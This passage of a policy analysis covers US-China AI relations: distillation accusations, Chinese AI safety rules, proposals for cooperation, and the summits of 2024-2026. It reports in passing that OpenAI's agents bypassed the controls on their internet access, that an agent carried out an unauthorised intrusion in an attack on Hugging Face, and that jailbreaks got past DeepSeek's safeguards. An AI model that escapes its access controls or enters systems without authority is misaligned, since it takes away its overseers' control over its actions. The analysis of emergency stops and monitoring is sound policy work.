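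On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of making distillation the core of their development, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and repeated the claim about Fable 5 and K3. The agencies published no logs or other data that an outsider could check. Their timeline also wrongly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though neither came out until after that period.

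Two days later Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave totals for several companies, though over periods of different lengths. Dividing by the number of days makes them easier to compare:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
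| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic has reasons to emphasize this, because it competes with these companies, supports export controls and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Moonshot declined to comment on the report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer questions about it, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Large-scale distillation probably took place, given the number of separate campaigns and the detail about each. The claim about Fable 5 is weaker, because Anthropic described the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models and counted only one distillation case that involved a stronger model.

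China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. The fullest English account of its reply, Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, reports three main arguments: that developers everywhere use distillation, that American companies have themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and that Washington is using its security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly. A second article, Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, objected that the agencies had offered no evidence. Beijing threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reported that Beijing remained willing to discuss AI risks.

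The ministry is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the accusation that Chinese companies used false accounts and resellers to get round a supplier's terms. An American company that trains on a Chinese model whose licence allows it is not breaking the supplier's terms. But breaking such terms is not obviously theft, and the American agencies did not show that the Chinese government had directed any of it.

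The numbers also don't fully support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 fragments of text, the total would be about 300 billion fragments, or 3% of the text in a pretraining run on 10 trillion. Good answers improve a model far more per fragment than ordinary web pages do, and they can shorten later training a great deal. But Alibaba would still need chips and its own methods to build the underlying model.

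Washington could slow this copying without China's consent. The agencies advised American companies to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers or switch them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Penalties are harder to impose. A US government panel had approved export restrictions on DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

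Beijing also has a reason to stop some of this traffic. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says one came from a user probably linked to the Chinese armed forces, who uploaded surveillance data, and others came from engineers building a police database. A Shanghai lawyer wrote in an online post cited by NDTV that Chinese regulators have begun to look at the resellers that carry such requests. A crackdown would serve both governments, even if neither called it cooperation.

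### What the companies do about safety

Chinese developers have made some of the same promises as American ones but have published less about how they keep them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Google and others. Signatories promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Z.ai missed that deadline.

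In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and protect them against theft, but the commitments set no level of risk at which a company would have to stop. The most detailed Chinese plan for such limits came from outside the companies, in a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

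Chinese AI companies have scored poorly in independent safety assessments. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave Z.ai and DeepSeek a D and Alibaba a D−, while Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+. But the American companies xAI and Meta also got a D, so nationality explains only part of the difference. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its graders gave credit for publishing safety plans, which favours companies that write a lot about them.

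Direct tests support this. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek does test for safety, and its paper on R1, published in *Nature* that month, rated the model's own protections as moderate. The company relied on additional filters in its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

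These assessments are about a year old, and the companies may have improved since then. But their commercial choices in 2026 are not reassuring. Z.ai advertised that GLM-5.3 matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding software flaws, though it lagged at exploiting them. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 to the general public because of its capabilities. Safeguards can also affect what trailing companies can copy. Anthropic said that Z.ai's researchers had tried to extract hacking skills from Fable 5, given up, and moved to models whose protections they considered weaker.

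### Could Beijing make them slow down?

Chinese regulators decide which AI products the public may use. Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a security assessment and then register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under the technical guidance, the developer tests the model on 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

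Registration gives Beijing a power over model releases that Washington lacks, but it would not slow research much. The test questions mostly concern political content, discrimination and similar harms, so a model could become far more capable and still pass. The rules also exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public in China, including any it uses only for its own research.

Companies obey quickly when regulators are specific. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable users' custom human-like agents before new rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, regulators told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Beijing was willing to slow AI companies that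 were already short of compute in order to help Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that it could slow them for another purpose.

The closest precedent for a pause comes from the video game industry. From July 2021 to April 2022, Chinese regulators approved no new games. Even companies as powerful as Tencent had to wait, though they could keep developing games and selling old ones. A freeze on releasing AI models would work in much the same way, so companies could still develop new models and sell existing ones.

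Stopping the development of AI models would be harder, and China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining shows how companies could evade such a rule. Mining, like AI training, uses warehouses of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. China's measured share of global mining fell from nearly half in April to zero in July, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. By September it was back above 20%, as miners resumed work covertly or stopped hiding their location. A large AI training run would be harder to hide than a bitcoin mine, because its chips have to sit close together and exchange data constantly. Smaller runs that improve an existing model would be easier to hide.

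Local governments could make evasion easier, because many have invested in the companies. In March 2025, investment funds linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Z.ai within about three weeks. Shanghai's state investment company has backed StepFun. Each city wants jobs, tax revenue and a famous company of its own. If Beijing ordered a halt, it would rely partly on local officials to report data centres their own cities had helped pay for. Companies could also move training abroad. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had already used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

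Only about a dozen Chinese companies train models near the frontier, and few of them have the chips for the largest training runs. Beijing could probably enforce a high ceiling on the FLOP used in a training run inside China. It would have much more trouble controlling distillation and post-training, which need fewer chips and can be done in many more places.

American companies face the same commercial pressure with far more money at stake. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, about 40 times Z.ai's at the end of August. The DeepSeek researcher who said he had no choice but to join an arms race described the same problem as the American employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but the Americans could publicly ask their government to help solve it. They have not persuaded Trump, who told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United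 States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran.

The US government would probably need a new law to impose a general limit on AI development, and competition law makes it risky for American companies to agree on one among themselves. The Chinese government can call a dozen executives to a meeting and tell them what to do, but those executives have good reason not to ask publicly for such an order. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and ten days later they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group. A Chinese executive who thought that AI was moving too fast would be wise to tell officials privately, so Chinese executives' public silence is weak evidence of what they believe.

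## Does China's interest in safeguards give a basis for cooperation?

Xi Jinping has said that AI must stay under human control, and Chinese regulators have proposed ways to keep it there. That is enough for the two governments to work together on incident reports, rules for AI agents and some kinds of research. But it is poor evidence that Beijing wants AI to develop more slowly. Chinese officials usually present safeguards as a way to develop AI quickly without accidents, and their word for preventing accidents also covers protecting the Communist Party's rule.

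### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, against accidents, and security, against adversaries and disorder. The Chinese terms for food safety, workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security all contain it. Translators have to pick an English word each time, so one Chinese subject can look like two. The official English title of China's main guidance on AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework, translates *anquan* as "safety". *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the same word as "security" in a September 2026 call by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, for a system to prevent and control AI "security risks".

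Xi moved between these meanings when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to the official translation, *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he asked countries to monitor AI's risks, prevent its abuse and keep it "always under human control". In the next sentence he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American export controls. In the translation, AI should be "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

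Zhang Hongshi, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, explained the phrase in the party newspaper *People's Daily* on 1 December. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (张, 2026), he listed invented answers, deepfakes and misuse of data as risks, alongside systems that escape control and endanger the public. He wanted humans to be able to step in when a high-risk system fails. He also favoured working with other countries on safety tests and emergency response, provided this protected China's national security and development interests.

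Chen put the party first. He began by warning that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk, as quoted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He said this threatened China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", which are all kinds of *anquan*.

American and Chinese officials could therefore agree to discuss AI safety but have different agendas. A similar disagreement arose over the internet in 2011, when China, Russia and two Central Asian states proposed a United Nations code of conduct on information security. Under the code, governments would curb information that undermined other countries' political stability. The United States wanted rules about attacks on networks and would not accept rules about speech. Barack Obama and Xi had more success in 2015 with a narrower promise,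 that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its companies. The United States later accused China of breaking the promise, but both sides knew what it prohibited. An AI agreement would likewise work better if it named specific acts and avoided the word "safety".

English-speaking governments have also blurred the distinction between safety and security. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name a few months later.

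### What the official documents propose

Xi was talking about AI risk long before ChatGPT. In October 2018 he told a study session of the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders, to guard against AI's potential risks, protect national security and keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable. In June 2026 the party newspaper, 人民日报, quoted these remarks in *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), which called AI a key variable in national security. The remarks date from 2018, so they are weak evidence of what Xi thinks of today's frontier models.

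In April 2025 Xi Jinping led a second Politburo session on AI and called the risks unprecedented. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies, and he repeated this list almost word for word in Shanghai. But he gave more attention to self-reliance, especially in chips and basic software. Chen's essay quotes his instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing AI.

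The most detailed Chinese thinking on frontier risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, published it with help from universities, laboratories and companies that included Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found nearly thirty risks in it. Three matter most for arms control:

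| Risk | What the drafters feared | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Terrorists could learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Keep sensitive material out of training data |
| Open-weight models | Flaws could spread to every product built on a model, and criminals could train malicious versions | Assess more carefully how flaws spread |
| Loss of control | A system could act without human authority | Keep the final decision with humans, and install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |

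A circuit breaker cuts a system off when it crosses a set limit. It works only if the system cannot bypass it, and OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls on their internet access in July 2026. A developer in Hangzhou also cannot cut off a copy of its model that someone is running in Brazil. The drafters had no real answer to that problem, which matters for China because its leading companies publish most of their models. Sheehan and Singer still considered it significant that an official document mentioned the danger at all.

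The framework is not binding, but Chinese guidance can become binding quickly. Within four months of the first version, the standards body behind it drafted a plan for technical standards to implement it, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content later took effect. Work on a standard for grading AI risks began ten days after the second version. The grade would depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A regulator could in principle set a limit on how intelligent a system may be, although nobody has proposed that.

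China's proposals to other countries give more space to development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. The plan recommended risk testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency procedures, but it also covered infrastructure, energy, open-source models and help for poorer countries. A year later Xi announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been established. Xinhua's *Xi Calls for Equitable Global AI Governance, Unveils New Cooperation Body* (2026) reported that it had 29 founding members.

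At the same conference, the Chinese hosts issued a chair's statement, which does not commit the countries present. Its text, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (新华网, 2026), comes closest of these documents to requesting restraint. The hosts asked the world's leading AI companies to pursue research and development prudently, put guardrails on their models and deploy frontier models safely, citing the threat to banks, power grids, telecoms and transport. They also called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, records of what agents do, and international mechanisms for managing a crisis.

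Chen's essay, published on 13 September in the CAC's magazine, is much less concerned with AI that acts on its own. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists his six risks as political subversion, cyberattacks, leaks and espionage, monopoly, strain on social governance, and a change in the nature of war. Loss of control is not in any of those headings. Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that cyberattacks were becoming automatic, though Martin noted that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either against China. Under monopoly, Chen complained that certain countries, in the name of national security, used their advantages in theory, models and compute to stop others from importing advanced technology.

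His remedies also focused mainly on strength. He called for firmer party leadership, a supervision platform and regular guidance on security risks. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that he wanted more research on AI chips and software. An American official could list much the same worries about China.

### Beijing's answer to Amodei

Amodei's September essay came out the day before Chen's. When asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Associated Press. A harsher editorial in *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, as reported in Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026).

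The editorial was right about part of the plan. Amodei wanted to keep chips from China and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and he wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. A Chinese official who shared all his fears about AI agents would still have good reason to reject a proposal centered on keeping China behind. But the editorial's argument is about his motives, and a company with selfish motives can still be right about a danger. Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantage by delaying its own next model.

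Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) pointed out that Beijing was playing down American alarm about AI while its own intelligence chief was warning of the dangers. Chen did not mention the American companies' calls to slow down, and Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. The two positions are compatible if Beijing is mostly worried about what foreigners might do with AI. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read the essay that way. He told Infobae that Beijing was entering talks with Washington with rivalry in mind, and that it would never trade political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement.

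Some influential Chinese figures favour cooperation but dislike the terms on which Americans offer it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025 that cooperation on AI safety had to rise above geopolitical interference. Chinese scientists have supported specific limits when the proposal did not single out China. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed a statement of red lines with Western colleagues, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That is close to a limit on the automated AI research that now worries American laboratories. Scientists cannot commit their governments, but the statement shows that people in both countries can agree on a specific limit.

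### Three explanations for Beijing's interest

One explanation is that Chinese leaders really fear losing control of AI. The framework puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI, and it seems to be written mainly for Chinese readers. The CAC released it during China's annual cybersecurity week, although the United Nations General Assembly the following week would have been a better venue for diplomacy. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote an official explainer of the framework, considered the attention to extreme risks one of its most important changes. The Communist Party also has its own reason to fear losing control, because it tolerates no independent centre of power and, as Sheehan and Singer pointed out, AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too.

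A second explanation is that Beijing mainly wants to control information and the people who use AI. By mid-2026 more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications, according to Cowhig, and each can ask a chatbot about subjects the censors have removed from the press. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Infobae the example of a fake video of Xi making an announcement, which could cause chaos before officials had time to deny it. This explanation fits the law better than the first. Sheehan and Singer found that politically sensitive content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and that privacy, discrimination and jobs had been secondary.

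The third explanation is diplomatic. By talking about safety, Beijing can present itself as a responsible power, win support in poorer countries and argue that export controls are unfair. In Shanghai Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and promised 30 of them an AI weather-warning system. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new world organisation would represent China abroad while the CAC kept its own rules at home. If so, anything agreed in the organisation might never be applied in Chinese data centres.

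Different parts of the government probably have different motives. A technical committee that has studied AI agents, a ministry that hunts spies and a diplomat who needs votes at the United Nations can all sign a sentence about keeping AI under human control. The following actions would reveal which motive prevails when they conflict:

| Possible action by Beijing | If it fears losing control | If it wants to control information | If it wants diplomatic gains |
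|---|---|---|---|
| Binding safety rules for models that companies use only internally | Likely | Unlikely, because the public never sees the output | Unlikely |
| Holding back a Chinese model that testers could not reliably control | Likely | Only if the model also produced forbidden content | Unlikely, because rivals would benefit |
| Telling Washington about a serious accident with a Chinese model | Likely if it could spread abroad | Unlikely | Only if the report made China look good |
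| Staying interested in safeguards after the United States had eased its chip controls | Yes | Yes, at home | Less than before |

Speeches about human control are weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI, because it would make them under any of the three explanations. Suppose the three are equally likely to be the main one, and the chance of such a speech is 95% under the first, fear of losing control, 80% under the second and 90% under the third. Hearing a speech then raises the probability of the first explanation only from 33% to 36%. If Beijing had a 50% chance of imposing binding rules on internal models under the first explanation and a 5% chance under the others, seeing such rules would raise that probability from 33% to 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one binding rule that Beijing would otherwise be unlikely to impose would be more informative than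 another decade of conference speeches.

On present evidence, most of what China enforces is meant to control information, and much of what it proposes abroad serves diplomatic aims. Its technical advisers do fear losing control of AI, but that fear has not yet led to a rule that would stop a Chinese company from building something. The evidence could change quickly, since the framework is little more than a year old and was drafted before the July attack on Hugging Face.

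The two governments can cooperate without sharing a motive. If an AI agent shut down a payment system, Washington would worry about the economy, Beijing would worry about both the economy and unrest, and both would want a warning. Motive matters more when a promise is hard to keep, because a government that made it for diplomatic reasons would drop it once those reasons no longer applied.

### What could the two countries work on together?

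*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways cooperation could help a rival. Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the follower more than the leader. It could also expose secrets, including some unrelated to AI, or give one side a chance to plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in something the other will use.

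They applied these tests to four kinds of work and found that verification research and shared protocols seemed easier for rivals to cooperate on than joint infrastructure or joint evaluations of models. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. Verification research is about checking claims, such as how much compute a training run used, and checking them does not improve any model. Evaluations are riskier because testers have to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also improve products. Asking a model to think step by step began as one of these techniques, and some developers now build the instruction into their systems.

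All 22 researchers worked at Western institutions, and they assessed the risks of cooperation but did not try to measure its benefits. To account for benefits, the ranking below also reflects how closely each area matches what both governments say they want. It splits some of the four areas into smaller ones because the risks within them vary so much.

| | Area | Shared interest | What a rival could learn |
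|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common definitions and reports of AI incidents | High | Little about methods, though an honest report exposes a failure |
| 2 | Rules for AI agents, such as limits on authority, activity records and emergency stops | High | Little, if the rules describe results and leave the technique open |
| 3 | Keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists | High | Little from a list of data to exclude, a lot from realistic tests |
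| 4 | Research on verification | Depends on whether either side expects to accept a limit | Some details of chips and data-centre security |
| 5 | Standards for protecting model weights from theft | Mixed, because each suspects the other of stealing | Weak points in existing defences, unless the standards stay general |
| 6 | Joint tests of models' hacking skills | High | Secret flaws, defended networks and ways to improve a model |
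| 7 | A shared computing centre for safety research | Low while Washington restricts chips | Possibly a great deal, and the rival could misuse the chips |

Incident reports come first because officials in both countries have asked for something like them, and because an AI accident can cross a border within minutes. Officials would first have to decide what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and who has to tell whom. The Hugging Face attack, for example, would have qualified if the threshold were an agent entering a computer system without authority. Washington could have kept silent about it if the threshold were economic damage above $100 million. The two governments have now agreed to open a channel, but they need a definition of this kind before anyone can use it reliably.

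Rules for agents look almost as promising. The chair's statement from Shanghai calls for limits on what agents may decide and records of what they do, and the framework adds emergency stops. American companies have had good reason to want the same things since July. The two governments could agree, for example, that an operator must be able to halt every copy of an agent within a set time, and let each company decide how. Neither government would have to see the other's models, but each would have to trust the other's word that its operators were complying.

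Hacking is the area where the two countries' shared interest in cooperating conflicts most with the risks. Chen's second warning was about AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and American officials worry about the same thing. But testing whether a model could help with such an attack requires a realistic target, and a country that described its power grid in enough detail for the test would also be showing the other how to attack it. A more modest idea is for the two countries to tell each other about flaws that AI finds in software they both use, but even that is difficult. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days, and American officials fear that Chinese hackers can use the flaws before anyone fixes them.

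In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Preventing accidental explosions made both countries safer, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A reliable method for stopping a runaway AI agent could be shared in the same way. Sharing it would be harder if the method also made agents more obedient and therefore more useful, as some alignment techniques have done. Publishing it openly would at least let both sides check for backdoors.

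The measures in the first three rows are worth taking for their own sake, and they would give Chinese and American officials practice in dealing with each other. But none of them restricts the size of a training run or the capability of a model, so both countries could take part in all of them while their companies trained larger models every few months.

### Why safeguards need not mean a slower pace

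Beijing's usual formula is to coordinate development and security, with neither giving way to the other. In one sentence, Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state both to support research on algorithms and build computing infrastructure and to strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. The legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (邹, 2026), compared AI to a fine horse that good rules would help to run both fast and steadily. Xi had used almost the same image in Shanghai. Chen wrote that innovation was the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement, which makes security a minimum to meet while pursuing another goal.

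Chinese policy outside the safety documents also promotes the development and use of AI. Through its 2025 AI Plus programme, the government wants AI used in science, industry, shops, public services and government offices. WAICO's stated purpose includes helping developing countries speed up their AI development. Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements and its actions.

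Better safeguards can even be a reason to go faster, as better brakes are for a driver. Let g be the pace of AI development and suppose that each unit of pace brings a benefit of 1. Expected harm grows with the square of the pace, because people have less time to notice mistakes, and safeguards prevent a share s of it. A government then chooses g to maximise

g − (1 − s)g²/2,

which gives g = 1/(1 − s).

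| | No safeguards (s = 0) | Safeguards that prevent half the harm (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen pace | 1 | 2 |
| Benefit | 1 | 2 |
| Expected harm | 0.5 | 1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.5 | 1 |

The government is better off and has good reason to support safeguards, but expected harm has doubled because the government used the extra protection to move faster. If some of that harm fell on other countries, they could end up worse off. The reasoning applies to Washington as much as to Beijing, since Trump has agreed to talk about AI risks while opposing anything that might stifle the technology.

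If safeguards took time to develop and money could not speed up the work, a government that accepted this would have to slow its companies whenever AI capabilities got too far ahead of safeguards. Zhang Hongshi came close to this idea when he wrote that safety technology should advance in step with AI, which is also the aim of pacing. But he wanted to achieve this through more safety research, and did not suggest holding AI back if that research fell behind.

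The request for prudence in the chair's statement is the other possible opening, but its significance depends on who has to be prudent. Most of the world's leading AI companies are American, so Beijing could make the request without giving anything up. It would mean more if the CAC applied it to Chinese companies. Z.ai advertises GLM-5.3's skill at finding software flaws, an ability that Chen treats as a threat when American models have it. If Chinese regulators told Z.ai to hold back its next model until they had tested its hacking skills, they would be accepting a delay for the sake of safety. None of the documents so far contains such a request to a named Chinese company.

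## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and to have humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons. An American official has also described a spoken agreement about other military decisions. None of these agreements limits the models that companies in either country may train.

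### From Geneva to Beijing

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials held one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the delegations published no joint text. The talks did not commit either government to any action or further meetings, and no second round followed while Biden was in office.

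The two presidents affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that military AI requires prudence. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise about their own arsenals in 2022 and China had not, so the statement was a bigger step for Beijing. But it covers only the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system could still judge from radar data whether missiles were incoming and recommend a response. A leader with six minutes to accept or reject that advice would have more formal than real control. Neither side offered the other a way to verify that it was keeping the promise, and either can drop it without notice because it is not a treaty.

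Xi raised AI again when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025. He listed it as a subject for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases, but the White House's response was unclear, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 mainly produced a new description of US-China relations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls them a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Trump also invited Xi to Washington in the autumn. Fudan University (2026) said the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic bilateral dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were more doubtful about what the new consultation channels would deliver. For AI, the visit mattered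 mostly because it led to the September summit.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The incident channel came out of trade talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those consultations as candid and constructive.

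Trump played down expectations on 24 September, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi wanted more, at least in public, and used the visit to urge safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

Each government then published its own account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appeared late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council's text came the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both:

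| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | Already established | The two sides agree to establish them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Both versions give the two governments the same duties, which are to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel. Neither version requires anyone to use the channel.

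The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence" (SI), and the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Most people use the term for something far more capable than today's models. Unless the two sides add a sentence defining it, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved did not qualify.

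Guo Jiakun, China's foreign ministry spokesman, called the talks an important pathway for global AI governance and said the United Nations should have the central role in that governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump doesn't want any global body to have such a role.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. They will draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi asked both countries to communicate and coordinate more on AI, to guard against its safety risks and keep it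 under human control. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared later that week.

The American record consists of interviews and a press briefing. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish such guardrails. Trump, however, described only a shared opinion when he told NBC that he and Xi thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails". When the interviewer asked what that meant, he answered that they "didn't get into the definition". Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which relies on Reuters, gives the same exchange. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails.

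Trump went further at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

On the same day, Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three different ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. An AI system that shot down incoming missiles on its own would break the first version but probably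 not the others. A commander who approved an operation once, then let drones choose their targets for a week, could claim to have followed the third.

No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

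Bessent's account is plausible in outline because it extends the Lima statement and fits what Xi says about human control, but it is less reliable in detail. In September the White House claimed an agreement on the term "super intelligence" that Beijing never confirmed. In Spain in February 2026, both governments declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 other countries endorsed. The understanding might not change much in practice, since the Pentagon's rules already require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen, but AI is not among the subjects Realitatea lists, which are strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations.

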